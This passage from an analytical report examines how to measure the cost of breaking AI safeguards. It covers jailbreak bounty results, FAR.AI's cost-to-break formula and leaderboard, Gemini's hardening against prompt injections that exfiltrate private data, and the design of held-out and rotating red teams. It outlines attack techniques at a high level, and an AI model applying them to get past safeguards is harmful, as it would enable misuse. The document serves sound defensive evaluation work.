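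But Anthropic changed the test along with the defense. For the last two versions, it replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with the marking scheme. It also paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions. The samples and marking scheme should help attackers, while smaller rewards for partial success could reduce the number of high-risk attacks that aren't universal. The protected model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5.

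These versions also went through something close to the patch-and-retest loop, because attacks on one system guided the design of the next. The totals don't separate newcomers from people who had attacked earlier versions, so readers can't tell from them whether the new design stopped attackers in general or mainly the kinds of attack earlier participants had used.

Participants in the paid program found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version in 569,000 queries, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the program did find some. The experts needed "substantial effort and automated tools", and the footnote doesn't say how many hours they spent. The program's result was therefore a poor guide to what stronger attackers could do. The difference between the two results doesn't measure how much the cost-to-break estimate was inflated, because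 the experts may have been more skilled than the participants.

In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### A price in dollars

FAR.AI's leaderboard gives a price for breaking each model's safeguards. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 jailbreaking techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. Twenty-three are core strategies that carry the harmful request, for instance by presenting it as the missing chapter of a technical handbook. The rest support a core strategy by giving the model a persona, encoding the text, adding a picture or asking a follow-up question. The techniques combine into more than 100 million valid attacks.

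Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 of these combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer built another 500 by hand. In July 2026 they reported that 63 of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one cost an average of about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Neither set contained a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

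A more detailed formula estimates what an attacker with a limited budget would spend in a single domain. The attacker picks a combination at random and tries it on eight harmful requests. If it fails on more than half, the attacker discards it and picks another. If it passes, the attacker continues to 103 requests in total and accepts it as universal if it works on at least 75% of them. (Timm and colleagues took the number 103 from a standard calculation of how many requests a test needs to tell a true success rate of 85% from one of 75%.) The expected cost is

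cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N / W) × D

*c* is the average price of one attempt, and *s* is the average chance that a combination passes the first screen, so the part in square brackets is the average number of attempts per combination. *N* is the number of combinations tested. *W* is the sum of each combination's chance of passing both stages, so N/W is the average number of combinations the attacker tries per success.

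*D* corrects for duplicates. If ten successful attacks share most of their techniques, they amount to little more than one idea, and an attacker searching at random is less likely to find that idea than any of ten unrelated ones. *D* is 1 when the successful attacks have nothing in common and rises as they overlap. The correction is similar to counting attack families instead of individual attacks.

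For example, suppose an attempt costs five cents, one combination in twenty passes the screen, *N* is 1,000, *W* is 20 and *D* is 2. The attacker makes 12.75 attempts per combination, which costs about 64 cents, and goes through 100 combinations. The expected cost is about $64.

With the real data, the formula gives these costs:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
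|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

The ranking of the models is more dependable than the dollar amounts. When Timm and colleagues varied the size of the first screen, Gemini's median cost across the five domains ranged from $285 to about $3,300, but the order of the models stayed the same. The costs also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software.

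### What the $14,200 bound covers

When the search finds nothing, *W* is close to zero and the formula would give an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues therefore replace *W* with ln 20, or about 3, the same step that produces the T/3 bound. If none of 1,000 random combinations is universal, then at 95% confidence at most about 0.3% of the pool is universal, and an attacker who draws from it at random must try at least 334 combinations on average.

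This result doesn't cover attacks that use a technique outside the 67, because none of the 1,000 could have included one. It is also compatible with as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks built from the same 67 techniques, which is 0.3% of the 100 million combinations.

The $14,200 figure is a lower bound on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could spend less. If the average were exactly $14,200, an attacker would have about a 10% chance of succeeding for less than $1,500.

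The bound is the same in all twelve cases in the table, although the models' prices differ. It is also the same for an attacker who skips the first screen, even though under the formula each failed combination costs that attacker about thirteen times as much. The bound therefore seems to be a common ceiling set by the size of the test, which makes it unsuitable for comparing Claude with GPT.

Skilled attackers don't search at random. Of the 500 attacks built by hand, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. At those rates, a skilled attacker would need to test one or two combinations for Grok and about two for Gemini, compared with 16 and 56 for a random search. The $278 cost applies to an attacker who has the software but no judgment about how to use it. The hand-built attacks also failed on Claude and GPT, which is better evidence that those two models are robust than the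 random search alone, although all 500 reflect one person's habits.

The biological results need extra caution because the automated judge missed 33% of the biological answers that human labels marked as successful. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biological request would score only 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. But some hand-built attacks reached 75% on the older Grok 4.3, so the judge must miss more answers from some attacks than from others.

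### The next edition's figures

None of this shows that tuning has inflated the first edition's figures. Cunningham and colleagues thank FAR.AI for red-teaming versions of their classifiers, so FAR.AI had some earlier influence on at least one of the companies. Claude Fable 5 may therefore resist some of FAR.AI's techniques because Anthropic had already seen them, but it may equally resist them because Anthropic's defense is strong. Three features of the leaderboard make it harder to tell these explanations apart in later editions.

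Timm and colleagues leave out adaptive search because it costs too much to run across so many combinations and requests. They also note that it can work especially well against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The $14,200 bound for Claude and GPT therefore applies to a method that a determined attacker would probably abandon. If a later edition includes adaptive search, the published cost for these models could fall even if their safeguards stay the same.

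They also recommend using this kind of test to improve safeguards. The software could generate millions of attacks as training data, and they advise developers to turn successful jailbreaks into templates for future tests. A developer who follows this advice will train the defense on the same pool that the next edition draws its attacks from. If the training works, Grok's cost in the chemical domain could rise 139-fold, from $102 to more than $14,200. The formula would give the same result whether the training stopped chemical jailbreaks in general or only those that use the 67 techniques.

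FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted version of the report before publication, partly to help them improve security. FAR.AI then becomes a development red team for any company that acts on the report. It plans to revise its techniques periodically, but this would help only to the extent that the new techniques differ from those the companies have seen.

These problems matter less if the test serves as a minimum standard, which is its stated purpose. A developer that blocks every common jailbreak meets that standard, even if it did so by training on the test. But the result is misleading if someone quotes it as the cost of breaking the model.

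FAR.AI has published one comparison between versions, testing Grok 4.3 in the week of June 29 and Grok 4.5 in the week of July 13. The hand-built attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four domains. Grok 4.5 evidently has stronger biological safeguards, but because the test used the same attacks on both versions, it can't show whether a new attacker would also find biology harder. There is also no sign that FAR.AI's findings prompted the change.

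### Evidence that hardening is real

Based on recent testing by their own team and others, Timm and colleagues believe that the best current safeguards are much stronger than their predecessors. They credit more than a year of work on layered defenses, beginning with Anthropic's classifiers in May 2025 and OpenAI's protections for ChatGPT Agent two months later. Their judgment is informed, since they attack these systems for a living, but they give no measurement to support it, and some of the testers had helped to improve the systems. Still, it would be odd for several teams to see an improvement if there were none.

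Two studies also provide direct evidence that trained defenses can stop attacks that were not in their training data. Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 attack prompts that used techniques and text transformations absent from the process that generated their training data. Some were entirely new, and some had been written to get past classifiers. The model blocked more than 95% of them with the improved classifier system and 14% without classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues split their data by attacker and tested their probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks were not used in training. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded.

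In both cases, the defense did far better than it would have if it had only memorised its training examples, so it had learned something more general than their wording. But both tests used saved attacks, so nobody could adjust an attack after the new defense blocked it. The tests support the claim that patches generalize, but they don't show how much effort the next successful attack would take.

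*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks against its predecessor, paired with examples of the correct response. The attacks were designed to make Gemini send a user's private information to the attacker. Training included attacks through email, but Google kept attacks through calendar events for testing.

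Google then ran three adaptive attacks against both models. TAP and actor-critic generate attacks in ordinary language, while beam search adds strings of seemingly random text. The table shows how often each method's best attack obtained a passport number and how many queries the method used to produce that attack.

| Route | Method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% (2,700 queries) | 53.6% (2,160) |
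| Email | Actor-critic | 66.2% (540) | 40.8% (1,560) |
| Email | Beam search | 74.8% (12,519) | 4.2% (12,519) |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% (4,320) | 94.6% (2,160) |
| Calendar | Actor-critic | 96.8% (16,740) | 59.6% (12,480) |
| Calendar | Beam search | 98.6% (125,188) | 0% (no success) |

On average, the attack success rate fell by 47 percentage points. It fell almost exactly as much for calendar events, which were not in the training data, as for email, which was. The hardening therefore transferred to a new setting, even against attacks adapted to the hardened Gemini model.

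The gains depended heavily on the method of attack. Beam search almost stopped working, while TAP still succeeded 94.6% of the time through the calendar. TAP's best attack on the hardened model took half as many queries as its best on the older one. These are single results, and TAP's two best attacks weren't equally successful, so they don't show that Gemini became easier to break. But there is no sign that the cost of attacking through the calendar with TAP went up.

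Shi and colleagues also replayed 1,799 prompts that they had optimized against Gemini 2.0, using tools left out of the training. The prompts succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The researchers say that without the adaptive tests they would have concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is.

Adding a written warning not to reveal private information helped where the training had failed, cutting TAP's success rate through the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning but without the training, the rate on Gemini 2.0 was 10.8%, so most of the protection came from the warning. Shi and colleagues caution that the warning probably works better in their simple test than it would against more complicated attacks, and that it could interfere when a user does want to share private information.

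The comparison between the two Gemini models has other limits. Gemini 2.5 is both hardened and more capable, and Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack. The training may therefore have helped more than the table suggests. On the other hand, Google used the same three methods to generate the training attacks and to test the result. Shi and colleagues expect some protection against other methods but call its extent "unquantifiable".

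Nasr and colleagues' search program needed a median of 13 queries against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model of the same generation, far fewer than the 2,160 that TAP used. But the tasks were different, and the search program could write a new attack for each scenario, while Shi and colleagues were looking for one attack that would work on many users.

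## Held-out red teams

To find out whether tuning has inflated a cost-to-break estimate, a developer needs a second estimate for the same version from a held-out red team, meaning one whose findings have not influenced the defense. Keeping a team held out is harder than it sounds, because its ideas can reach the developer through contact that people don't think of as reporting.

### What the developer must not have used

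A held-out red team has reason to withhold its failed attacks as well as its successful ones, because the failures show which ideas it is pursuing, and the company that runs the model can read them in its logs. Sometimes failed attacks can enter the defense's training data without anyone reading them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk of misuse low. That developer adds any jailbreak its output filter catches to its training data and updates its models every 24 hours. If a red team attacked this system from an ordinary account, the attempts the filter caught could be training the defense by the second day.

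Freezing the defense before the red team starts solves this part of the problem, because nothing the team does can then affect the version under test. It also makes it safer for the team to talk with the developer. *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* recommends regular technical discussions between evaluators and the developer before and during testing. These discussions help the attackers, but they can also reveal the team's plans. For example, a tester who keeps asking how the model handles images shows the developer where to look for weaknesses. If the developer froze the version before the first meeting, it can't use that hint to strengthen the version being tested.

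Freezing the defense before the held-out test does not remove the effects of earlier tuning. A tester who has moved over from the development red team will bring attack ideas that the developer has already patched. Shared tools cause the same problem. A prompt library contains old attacks, and an automated attacker tends to search in particular ways. If either one supplied training examples for the defense, a new team that relies on it will mostly repeat the development team's work.

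The model that judges whether an attack succeeded is easier to overlook. Suppose this judge misses a third of harmful answers, about the rate at which FAR.AI's judge missed biological ones. A filter trained on its labels will tend to block the harmful answers the judge flags and pass the ones it misses. In the extreme case, the judge misses every harmful answer that gets past the filter, so a held-out team using the same judge records no successes, however often it gets a harmful answer. The team therefore needs a different judge, or people to check a sample of the answers.

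### Borderline cases

In doubtful cases, it helps to ask whether the earlier patches would have slowed this team more than they slow an outsider.

A new team that receives the old team's notes still counts as held out, because the notes don't change the defense. The notes may save the team from repeating attacks that no longer work, or they may keep it thinking along the same lines as the old team. In the three-family example, a team with team B's habits needs 3.3 hours to break the final version. If it spent half its time reworking the two families that the developer had already closed, it would need 6.7 hours. The simplest precaution is to have the team work without the notes first, and to record separately the hours it spends before and after seeing them.

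A red team made up of the same people with new tools is only partly held out. With a program that translates any request into eighty languages, team A might find the Welsh weakness within minutes, and that would be a real break. But if team A found nothing, the result would mean less than if a new team had found nothing, because team A's members might use the program only where they had already searched. The new attackers in the Go experiment had a similar limitation because they shared a training algorithm with the development attacker.

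Two red-team firms may have staff who learned from the same public jailbreaks. If the second firm has never worked with the developer, it counts as held out. But by patching what the first firm found, the developer has also closed the attacks that the second would try first. If both firms report needing forty hours to break the defense, that figure probably holds for other testers with the same training, who may be the majority. It is weak evidence about anyone who learned elsewhere. To learn about unusual attackers, a developer has to hire a new team with different training.

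### How a held-out team gets used up

Once the developer patches what a held-out team found, that team's findings have influenced the defense, so the team counts as a development red team for the next version.

Suppose team B breaks the final version in the three-family example, and the developer closes family 3. The defense also has a fourth weakness, which lets through harmful questions hidden in pictures. Team B would find it once in 200 hours, and a new team D would find it once in 5. The patch raises team B's mean time to a break from about 3.3 hours to 200, which is 40 times as long as team D needs. An estimate based on team B would then be further off than the one team B had just exposed, which was 30 times too high.

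A held-out team loses much less of its value when it finds nothing, because findings reduce that value far more than hours of testing do. If the developer can't see the logs, it learns only that these people failed, which gives it nothing to patch. The developer can bring the same team back for the next version, although the team will have gained some experience.

### What limited feedback buys

Statisticians have worked out a precise version of this problem for test data. Machine-learning researchers usually set aside part of their data as a holdout set, which they use only to measure how well a finished model does on examples it was not trained on. The measurement is valid because the model doesn't depend on the holdout set. In practice, researchers look at the score, change the model and measure again, and after enough rounds the model may fit the holdout set by accident.

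Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that researchers can safely reuse a holdout set many times if they learn very little from each use. In their method, researchers query the holdout set only through a program. If a result on the training data also holds on the holdout set, the program only confirms it, which reveals one bit of information. If the result doesn't hold, the program gives a figure with random noise added. The number of questions the program can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, but only while failed checks stay below a limit that grows with the square of that size. As with red teams, failures use up the holdout set much faster than passes do.

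The simplest argument is based on counting the possible answers. If a researcher has received *k* bits, at most 2^k different histories could have led to the next model. If each history produces a misleading result with probability at most β, the chance of being misled is at most 2^k × β.

The same reasoning works for a secret attack suite. Suppose a tester draws 500 attacks at random from what attackers would try. The developer submits a version, and the tester replies "pass" if none of the attacks works and "fail" otherwise. After each "fail", the developer changes the defense and submits it again, up to ten times. Until it passes, the developer has learned nothing except that it failed, so its ten versions can't reflect the content of the suite. A version on which a share *p* of all possible attacks works has at most an exp(−500p) chance of passing. The chance that at least one of ten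 such versions passes is at most ten times that. Setting the total to 5% gives

10 × exp(−500p) = 0.05, so p = ln 200 / 500 ≈ 1.1%

| Versions the developer may submit | Highest attack success rate compatible with a pass, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 1.5% |

A hundred attempts make the bound only two and a half times weaker. If the tester instead returns the attacks that worked, there is no useful bound, because the developer can block those 500 attacks and pass with the true rate almost unchanged. However, a developer given limited feedback learns that its defense is weak but not where, so it can't repair the weakness directly.

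Scores reveal more than a pass or fail, and *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how an entrant in a machine-learning competition can exploit them. The entrant submits random labels many times, and by luck about half of the submissions score slightly better than a coin toss. The entrant keeps those and combines them by taking a majority vote on each label. The combined answer climbs the leaderboard but does no better than chance on fresh data. A developer could overfit to a held-out red team in the same way, by trying many arbitrary changes to a defense and keeping those that increased the hours the team needed to break it.

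Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. On an ordinary leaderboard, this attack can produce an error that grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 makes the error ten times larger. The same increase raises the Ladder's worst-case limit on the error by only about a quarter.

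The protection weakens if one person enters under several names. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same problem would arise if several companies tuned their defenses against one secret suite and compared results.

### Whether attackers wear out like test data

In practice, heavy reuse of test data has done less harm than these worst cases suggest. Blum and Hardt examined a photo-rating competition on Kaggle with 200 teams and 1,785 usable submissions. The organisers kept back 8,400 test examples that did not count towards the public leaderboard. Submissions fitted to the leaderboard should have done worse on these hidden examples, but the top 50 generally did slightly better, by an amount that chance could explain. Blum and Hardt suggest this is because entrants who check only whether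 their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports a broader test on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images on which researchers had competed for almost a decade. The team built new test sets by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell on the new images, but it fell less for later models than for earlier ones, even though the later models had the most opportunity to fit the old test sets. Each percentage point gained on the old images corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new ones. The team concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that reuse of the old test sets had not caused the drop.

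The competitors saw only their scores, whereas a developer in the patch-and-retest loop sees the attacks and trains on them, so the comparison should not reassure defenders of the loop. The ImageNet equivalent would be training a classifier on the test images, which would make its test score useless as a measure of accuracy on new images.

Attackers also choose their inputs, and they try something else when their usual trick stops working. A tester therefore can't collect "the same kind of attacks" again for a new version of the defense. By contrast, a photograph of a dog stays the same after a classifier has learned to recognise dogs, so a second collection made by the same procedure is a fair check on the first.

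Accuracy is also an average over thousands of images, so fitting a model to a handful of them hardly changes it. But a red team's cost-to-break estimate can change completely when the developer fixes two or three weaknesses.

The image results suggest that a tester can probably reuse one secret suite across many versions, as long as the developer receives only a score and can't recover the attacks from its logs. The score would still cover only static attacks.

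A held-out team may do better than the development team simply because it is more skilled, so its success doesn't prove that the defense was overfitted to the development team. Similarly, the ImageNet classifiers did worse on the new images without any overfitting, though the images were only slightly different.

### Refuting a figure and supporting one

A fresh red team can quickly expose a greatly inflated estimate. Suppose a developer reports that a break takes 100 hours, but a fresh team would need only 10 on average. The chance that the fresh team finds nothing in 30 hours, less than a week of one tester's time, is exp(−3), or 5%.

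One break doesn't refute the developer's figure, though, because a team with a true mean of 100 hours would still break in within 30 hours 26% of the time. Dividing the 30 hours among six testers who work for five hours each and don't share results gives a better test. At least two of them will break in 76% of the time if each has a mean of 10 hours, but only 3% of the time if each has a mean of 100. Two breaks would therefore be good evidence that the reported figure is much too high for testers like these.

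Supporting a high figure takes far longer. By the T/3 rule, a claim of 100 hours requires about 300 hours of testing without finding a break, or seven and a half weeks of full-time work for one person. At an invented rate of $150 an hour, the 30-hour test costs $4,500 and the 300-hour test costs $45,000.

To have a reasonable chance of passing, the defense also has to be much better than claimed. If the team's true mean time to a find is exactly 100 hours, it will go 300 hours without one only 5% of the time. For an even chance of passing, the mean would have to be about 430 hours.

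The developer spends all that money on a claim about one team. On the version with family 3 patched, team B has a 22% chance of finding nothing in 300 hours, and team D would still need only five hours on average. A developer with a limited budget is usually better off paying a fresh team for a short test before publishing a figure.

### Findings that the team must report

A red team is easiest to keep held out if it never tells the developer what it finds. But it has to report a severe weakness, such as a universal jailbreak for biological weapons in a widely used chatbot, even if doing so ends its usefulness as an independent check.

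Under long-standing rules in computer security, someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. In September 2025, the AI Security Institute published a post with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on adapting this kind of disclosure to AI safeguards.

If the product has not been released, the red team can finish its test before reporting a weakness, because no outsider can exploit it in the meantime. After release, the delay should depend on how quickly someone could do harm. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that brings a rising risk under control within a month, a period they call arbitrary. In their simulation, which uses made-up but detailed inputs, the risk takes three months to cross the acceptable limit after a universal jailbreak appears, because a novice needs a long time to build a weapon. On those assumptions,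 finishing a 30-hour test before reporting adds little danger. Clymer and colleagues warn that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. In that case, the team should report at once and accept a shorter test.

A workable rule is to report the weakness, patch it, and have another unused team test the new version. The first team's result remains valid for the version it attacked. If the patch did not make anything worse, the old estimate also serves as a cautious estimate for the patched version, and the developer needs another team only if it wants to claim a higher cost to break.

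Getting a clean result from a fresh red team can be expensive. If each new team has a 50% chance of finding something serious, the developer will need two teams on average to get one test with no serious findings. If the chance is 80%, it will need five. Each team also has to learn the product, get access and meet the company's security rules, and skilled teams already seem to be scarce.

Under this rule, a developer that keeps hiring red teams until one finds nothing may eventually pass by luck. Littlewood and Wright had a similar concern about nuclear plants. The developer therefore has to publish the results of every team it hired, including those whose findings it has since patched.

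### Official guidance

Official guidance on testing safeguards emphasizes who the testers are more than whether the developer has already learned from them. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) recommends that developers have third parties either gather evidence about their safeguards or assess the evidence the developers have gathered. It also recommends regular reassessment, since new jailbreaks keep appearing. A developer could follow both recommendations using an outside team that had helped repair the last four versions.

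Clymer and colleagues, several of whom work at the Institute, address this problem directly. In their paper, the developer does not train on the red team's queries "except via vulnerability patching", so that the safeguards don't overfit to the team's strategies. This exception is large because the developer patches during the test after every third harmful request that a tester gets answered, or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. The test includes patching because real attackers would face it too. But the red team also keeps attacking for months after release, and by then the developer has tuned the defense against many of its successful attacks.

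Other parts of Clymer and colleagues' plan would bring in fresh ideas. Testers may search social media for new jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, and a public bounty program would let newcomers take part. The developer would also drop contractors who do much worse than the rest. This is meant to keep people motivated, but it could also remove testers whose best ideas the developer has already patched.

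The most specific rules are in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that applies to the most advanced models. Signatories must have independent external evaluators test such a model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. Signatories may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission. That rule stops them from learning the evaluators' attacks from the logs, and it would let a team that found nothing return as a held-out team for the next version.

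The code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. For one tester working eight hours a day, that is 160 hours. If the tester found nothing, the result would support a claim of about 53 hours, so one tester working the minimum period couldn't support a claim of 100 hours.

The code defines an evaluator as independent if it doesn't rely on the company for money, operations or management and is free to reach its own conclusions. This protects against evaluators who go easy on a client but not against tuning, because a government team that has spent two years helping a company fix its safeguards can meet this definition and still be a development red team. The code's three qualifications for evaluators cover expertise, information security and confidentiality, but not earlier work on the same defense.

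Companies must also describe the limitations of their safety measures in a report to the EU's AI Office. One example in the code is that training on bad behaviour may make future cases harder to identify, which is similar to the problem of tuning against a red team. Companies must also explain in the report why they chose their evaluators. They could easily add which earlier versions those evaluators had attacked and which of the evaluators' findings they had patched.

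## Rotating red teams and comparisons between teams

A held-out test measures one version of a defense, and its result is out of date after the next update. Under a rotation, at least one red team that has never attacked the defense before attacks each version, so the developer gets results from a first encounter for every version.

The three-family example shows the difference once we add the fourth weakness, which involves pictures. Suppose team A almost never thinks of pictures. The table shows how long a first-time team and a returning team would need to break each version.

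| Version | First-time team (hours) | Returning team (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A: 1.6 | None |
| Families 1 and 2 patched | B: 3.3 | A: 100 |
| Family 3 patched as well | D: 5 | B: 200 |

The defense has become more than a hundred times harder for returning teams to break, but first-time teams still break it within a few hours. Rotating the teams has also improved the repairs, because each new team showed the developer a weakness that the previous team would almost never have found.

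A red team that sits out a few versions doesn't become fresh again, because the defense still contains patches based on its ideas. It might become fresh if the developer replaced the whole defense and kept the team's old attacks out of the new training data.

### What newcomers find

The best evidence on newcomers comes from bug bounties, programs in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws in their software. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 of these programs on HackerOne, a website that runs them for many companies. Within one program, the chance that a researcher makes a *k*-th find falls roughly as k^−1.85, so a tenth find is about 1.4% as likely as a first. Across all the programs, the chance falls only as k^−1.05, so a tenth find is about 9% as likely as a first. People who had stopped finding flaws in one product could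 evidently still find them in others.

Maillart and colleagues conclude that each person brings a particular set of skills and soon finds what those skills can uncover in one product. They advise companies to focus on recruiting new participants rather than keeping successful ones. They also criticise Uber for using its program to select researchers to hire, since people who don't expect a job may lose interest and new people may stop joining.

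Money could explain part of the pattern. A newly launched program still has flaws that are easy to find, and Maillart and colleagues found that existing programs received fewer reports in months when new ones opened. Some researchers may therefore have left while they still had ideas. The data also don't record hours worked, so they can't show how quickly a newcomer finds a flaw.

Counting how often two people report the same flaw is another way to see whether people find different things. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) covers more than 2,600 software vulnerabilities, of which 12.7% had a second, independent discoverer. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for the Android phone system. These figures exclude repeat reports from the same person and duplicates that Google's testing software generated automatically. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and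 Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) uses a much larger set of reports on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. It gives rates of about 4% to 12%, depending on the browser and on whether the flaw was in a finished or a development release.

The true overlap is probably higher. Once the company repairs a flaw, nobody else can find it in the current version, and some people won't report duplicates, which usually earn nothing. A browser flaw is also a specific mistake in the code, which is much narrower than an attack family, so two red teams' finds would probably overlap more.

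Atefi and colleagues also compared the flaws that the companies' own staff reported with those from outsiders. The reports differed in the kind of flaw, the part of the browser affected and the severity. In Firefox, staff most often reported flaws in the JavaScript compiler, while outsiders most often reported flaws in the code that represents a page's contents. Some of this difference must reflect where people were looking, since staff spend more of their time on unfinished releases. Whatever the reason, a developer who relies on one group will miss some flaws the other would find.

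Outside researchers aren't a perfect stand-in for attackers either. They seldom reported flaws in the part of Firefox that attackers exploited most often. Atefi and colleagues warn against generalizing from this comparison because they could identify only 18 exploited flaws in Firefox and 37 in Chromium.

### Two teams on two versions

A new team is slow while it learns the system. If team B needs eight hours to learn the product before it can attack effectively, its time on the final three-family version rises from 3.3 hours to 11.3. The inflation factor then appears to be 9 instead of 30, and a developer who published 11.3 hours would overstate the time needed by any attacker who already knew the product. A different team also makes the first attack on each version, so a rise in time from one version to the next may mean only that the latest team is less skilled.

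The remedy is to have the old team and the new team each attack both the old version and the new one, in random order. For each team, the developer divides the time taken to break the new version by the time taken to break the old one, then compares the two ratios. A team that is half as fast as another takes twice as long on both versions, so its slowness cancels out of the ratio.

| What happened | Team A, old to new (hours) | Team B, old to new (hours) | Team A's increase | Team B's increase |
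|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches closed families 1 and 2 | 1.6 to 100 | 2.0 to 3.3 | 61-fold | 1.7-fold |
| The same, with team B at half speed | 1.6 to 100 | 4.0 to 6.7 | 61-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Patches slowed every family fiftyfold | 1.6 to 82 | 2.0 to 100 | 50-fold | 50-fold |

The patches slowed team A about 37 times as much as team B (61 divided by 1.7). The inflation factor on the final version is 30 because team A was slightly faster to begin with. The same ratio is 1 in the last row, so comparing the teams separates real hardening from tuning, which team A's hours alone could not do.

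A fixed delay doesn't cancel out in the same way. Suppose the patches really did slow every family fiftyfold, and team B loses eight hours on whichever version it attacks first. With half its members starting on each version, team B averages 6 hours on the old version and 104 on the new one. That is a 17-fold increase, compared with 50-fold for team A, so the developer would see signs of tuning where there was none. Randomizing the order only spreads the delay evenly across the two versions. To remove it, the new team has to practise on the product, preferably on a third version, before anyone starts counting hours.

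Attacks also carry over between versions. If the patches have only closed weaknesses, anything that breaks the new version will break the old one too, and a tester who breaks the new version first can then break the old one within minutes. Redwood's contractors had to write new sentences for each version of the story filter, which limited this problem. With universal jailbreaks, it is safer to divide each team at random and have each person attack only one version.

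Team A has already broken the old version and remembers how, so its recorded time from the first round is a better figure than a new attempt. But that time comes from before team A gained experience. If the team has since become twice as fast, the increase will look like 30-fold instead of 61-fold. This error makes the comparison less likely to indicate tuning that isn't there.

The comparison needs a lot of data. In the waiting-time model, if each team makes five finds on each version, the result is uncertain by a factor of about six in either direction. Five finds are enough to distinguish 37 from 1, but detecting a factor of two would take more than 30 finds by each team on each version. Team A would need about 500 hours to make even five finds on the final version.

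Searches that end without a break still contain information. Talokar and colleagues use it by borrowing a method from medical statistics that accounts for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. For each harmful task, they estimate the hazard, which is the chance that the next strategy works given that all the earlier ones failed. They then compare hazards between languages within the same task, so that a language doesn't look safer just because its tasks were harder. A developer could compare teams and versions in the same way. In the three-family example, the patches cut the hazard to 1.6% of its old value for team A and to 60% for team B. The method relies on this proportion staying the same throughout a search, which may not happen if one team runs out of ideas sooner.

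### Estimating what remains from the overlap

Two teams that attack the same version can also help to estimate how many attack families nobody has found yet. Suppose one team finds 12 families, another finds 10, and 4 of these are the same. The first team had already found 4 of the second team's 10, or 40%. If the second team's finds are a fair sample of all the families, then the first team's 12 are about 40% of the total:

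total = 12 × 10 / 4 = 30

The teams know of 18 families between them, so about 12 remain.

Biologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals they catch, releasing them and counting how many marked ones appear in the next catch. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, proposed applying the method to security flaws, with three or more independent teams attacking the same target. He recommends a small-sample correction that adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result, which here gives 27.6 instead of 30. The uncertainty is much larger than this correction. Even if every assumption holds, an overlap of four is compatible with any total from 19 to about 90.

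The developer needs to wait until the second team has finished before repairing the flaws the first team found. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes this arrangement for software, where one group reviews the code and leaves the flaws in place to see whether the testers find them again. If the developer patches the flaws before the second team finishes, that team can't find the same families, and the formula gives a total that is far too high. For the same reason, a developer can't calculate the overlap between teams that attacked different versions in a rotation.

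When two teams think alike, the estimate of how many families remain unfound is too low. Suppose a defense has 60 open families, but both teams learned from the same forums and could only think of the same 20. Each team finds 10 of those 20, and by chance they share 5. The formula gives 10 × 10 / 5 = 20, which is correct for the families on the forums but omits the other 40. When the teams have opposite habits, the estimate is too high, because they share few finds even when little remains.

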